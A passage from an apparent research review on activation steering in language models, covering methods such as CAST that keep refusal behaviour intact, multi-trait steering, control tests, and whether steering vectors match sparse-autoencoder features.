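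COAST also protects whatever is prominent in the sample of text, so a behaviour that rarely appears there gets little weight, even if the researcher cares about it. Researchers can give chosen directions more weight in the formula, but then they need to know which directions to protect. Nguyen and colleagues tested general abilities such as mathematics and common sense, so their results don't show whether the method reduces side effects on other behaviours.

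Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, protect one particular behaviour. Steering a model for an unrelated purpose can make it less reliable at refusing harmful requests, and their method, CAST, tries to remove this safety cost from a steering vector v while keeping the intended effect. The correction has the same form as the projection formula,

v* = v − (v·r)·r,

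but r does not come from a contrast set. An optimisation procedure adjusts r so that the steered model refuses harmful requests at least as readily as the unsteered one. It does so under two constraints. On prompts about the target behaviour, the model's output must stay close to what the original vector produced, and the model must not refuse harmless requests more often than it did without steering.

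The researchers tested CAST in three models on vectors for accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. On average, the corrected vectors had 88 per cent of the original steering effect in one model, and 105 and 113 per cent in the other two. Average safety scores returned to within one percentage point of the unsteered level or improved on it. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most about 4 points compared with the original vectors. Removing the direction that earlier work had identified with refusal recovered much less safety, so that direction was a poor guide to which part of the vector caused the side effect.

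The separation depends on the constraints. In one test, the original vector raised the behaviour score by 1.68 points out of 10 and the corrected vector raised it by 1.75. Without the constraint on the steering effect, the optimised vector lowered the score by 1.34 points. Removing more than one direction did not help. In a test with the power-seeking vector, removing one direction kept the whole effect of 1.1 points, while removing two left 0.49 and removing eight left 0.95. Li and Kasneci conclude that the loss of safety is separable from the intended effect, but their method protects only the behaviours in its objective. Each further behaviour would need its own prompts and constraint. The researchers also chose three behaviours that respond unusually well to steering.

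Steering several behaviours at once raises a related problem, because each vector changes the activations that the next one acts on. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) therefore trains each trait's probe on activations that the earlier vectors have shifted. Without this step, the model was significantly less successful at showing several target traits together.

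Some combinations of traits may be impossible to produce fully, however researchers compute the vectors. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) analyse a simplified model in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, where a trait's score rises in proportion to the push along its direction. If two directions have a cosine of 0.4, the second vector needs only about 0.6 of its usual strength, because the first supplies the rest. If the cosine is negative, no strength of the second vector fully produces both traits. Real models follow this rule only loosely, because cosines predict measured side effects poorly.

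### Checking the result

None of these methods guarantees a selective direction, so each direction has to be tested for its effect on behaviour. A basic control is to steer along random directions, as Ong and colleagues did. A stricter control is to shuffle the labels in the contrast set and recompute the direction. The shuffled direction reflects how activations in that set normally vary, whereas a random direction may lie mostly in dimensions to which the model is insensitive.

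The test prompts should differ from the contrast set in topic and format as well as wording. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that directions for the Big Five were useful for detecting traits, but their effect as steering vectors depended strongly on context. An explicit description of a personality in the prompt consistently overrode the steering.

New prompts should also include cases that the model already handles well. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) did this for steering meant to correct faulty reasoning. On rules that the model could already apply, the steering often pushed all answers towards one label. Suppose a model too often calls invalid arguments valid. A vector that makes it answer "invalid" more often will raise its score on invalid arguments without improving its reasoning, and only a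 test that includes valid arguments will reveal this. Buchan's test of sycophancy included the same kind of check by measuring agreement with correct facts.

Researchers also need to measure many behaviours besides the target. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish general specificity, which means preserving fluency and unrelated abilities, from control specificity, which means preserving properties closely related to the target. For flattery, the related properties would include agreement, warmth and willingness to criticise, and tests of general ability would miss changes in these. With 66 other behaviours and the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, about three would appear to change by chance, so a long list needs a stricter threshold.

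Researchers should measure how steering each behaviour affects the other, because the two effects may differ. They should also use prompts on which both behaviours can increase or decrease, and compare steering vectors at strengths that change their target behaviours by the same amount.

A vector can pass all these tests without being the model's own representation of the behaviour. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla examined steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, made with four methods at five layers. If a vector encodes a concept, breaking it down into the features of a sparse autoencoder should reveal the features for that concept. The relevant features were among the top 20 in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Where vectors did appear to match the autoencoder's features, most of those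 features concerned formatting and syntax. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour, which came from direct optimisation, were nearly perpendicular to the features of the concepts they controlled.

Suppose later layers read a concept from the first coordinate of an activation and ignore the second. Adding (1, 0) then has the same effect on the output as adding (1, 10), although the cosine between the two vectors is only about 0.1. An optimisation procedure that scores vectors only by this effect would not favour the first over the second.

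The autoencoder may also cause part of the mismatch. Mueller and colleagues found that autoencoders spread even simple concepts over many features, and they cite other work in which the features that detected a concept in the input differed from those that controlled it in the output. Shukla therefore proposes testing a vector's structure separately from its effect, by checking whether the vector matches its concept's features more closely than suitable random baselines do. The behavioural tests may be enough for somebody who only wants to make a model flatter less. But the angle between two effective steering vectors is weak evidence about whether agreement and flattery share a component, unless the vectors also pass a structural test like Shukla's.
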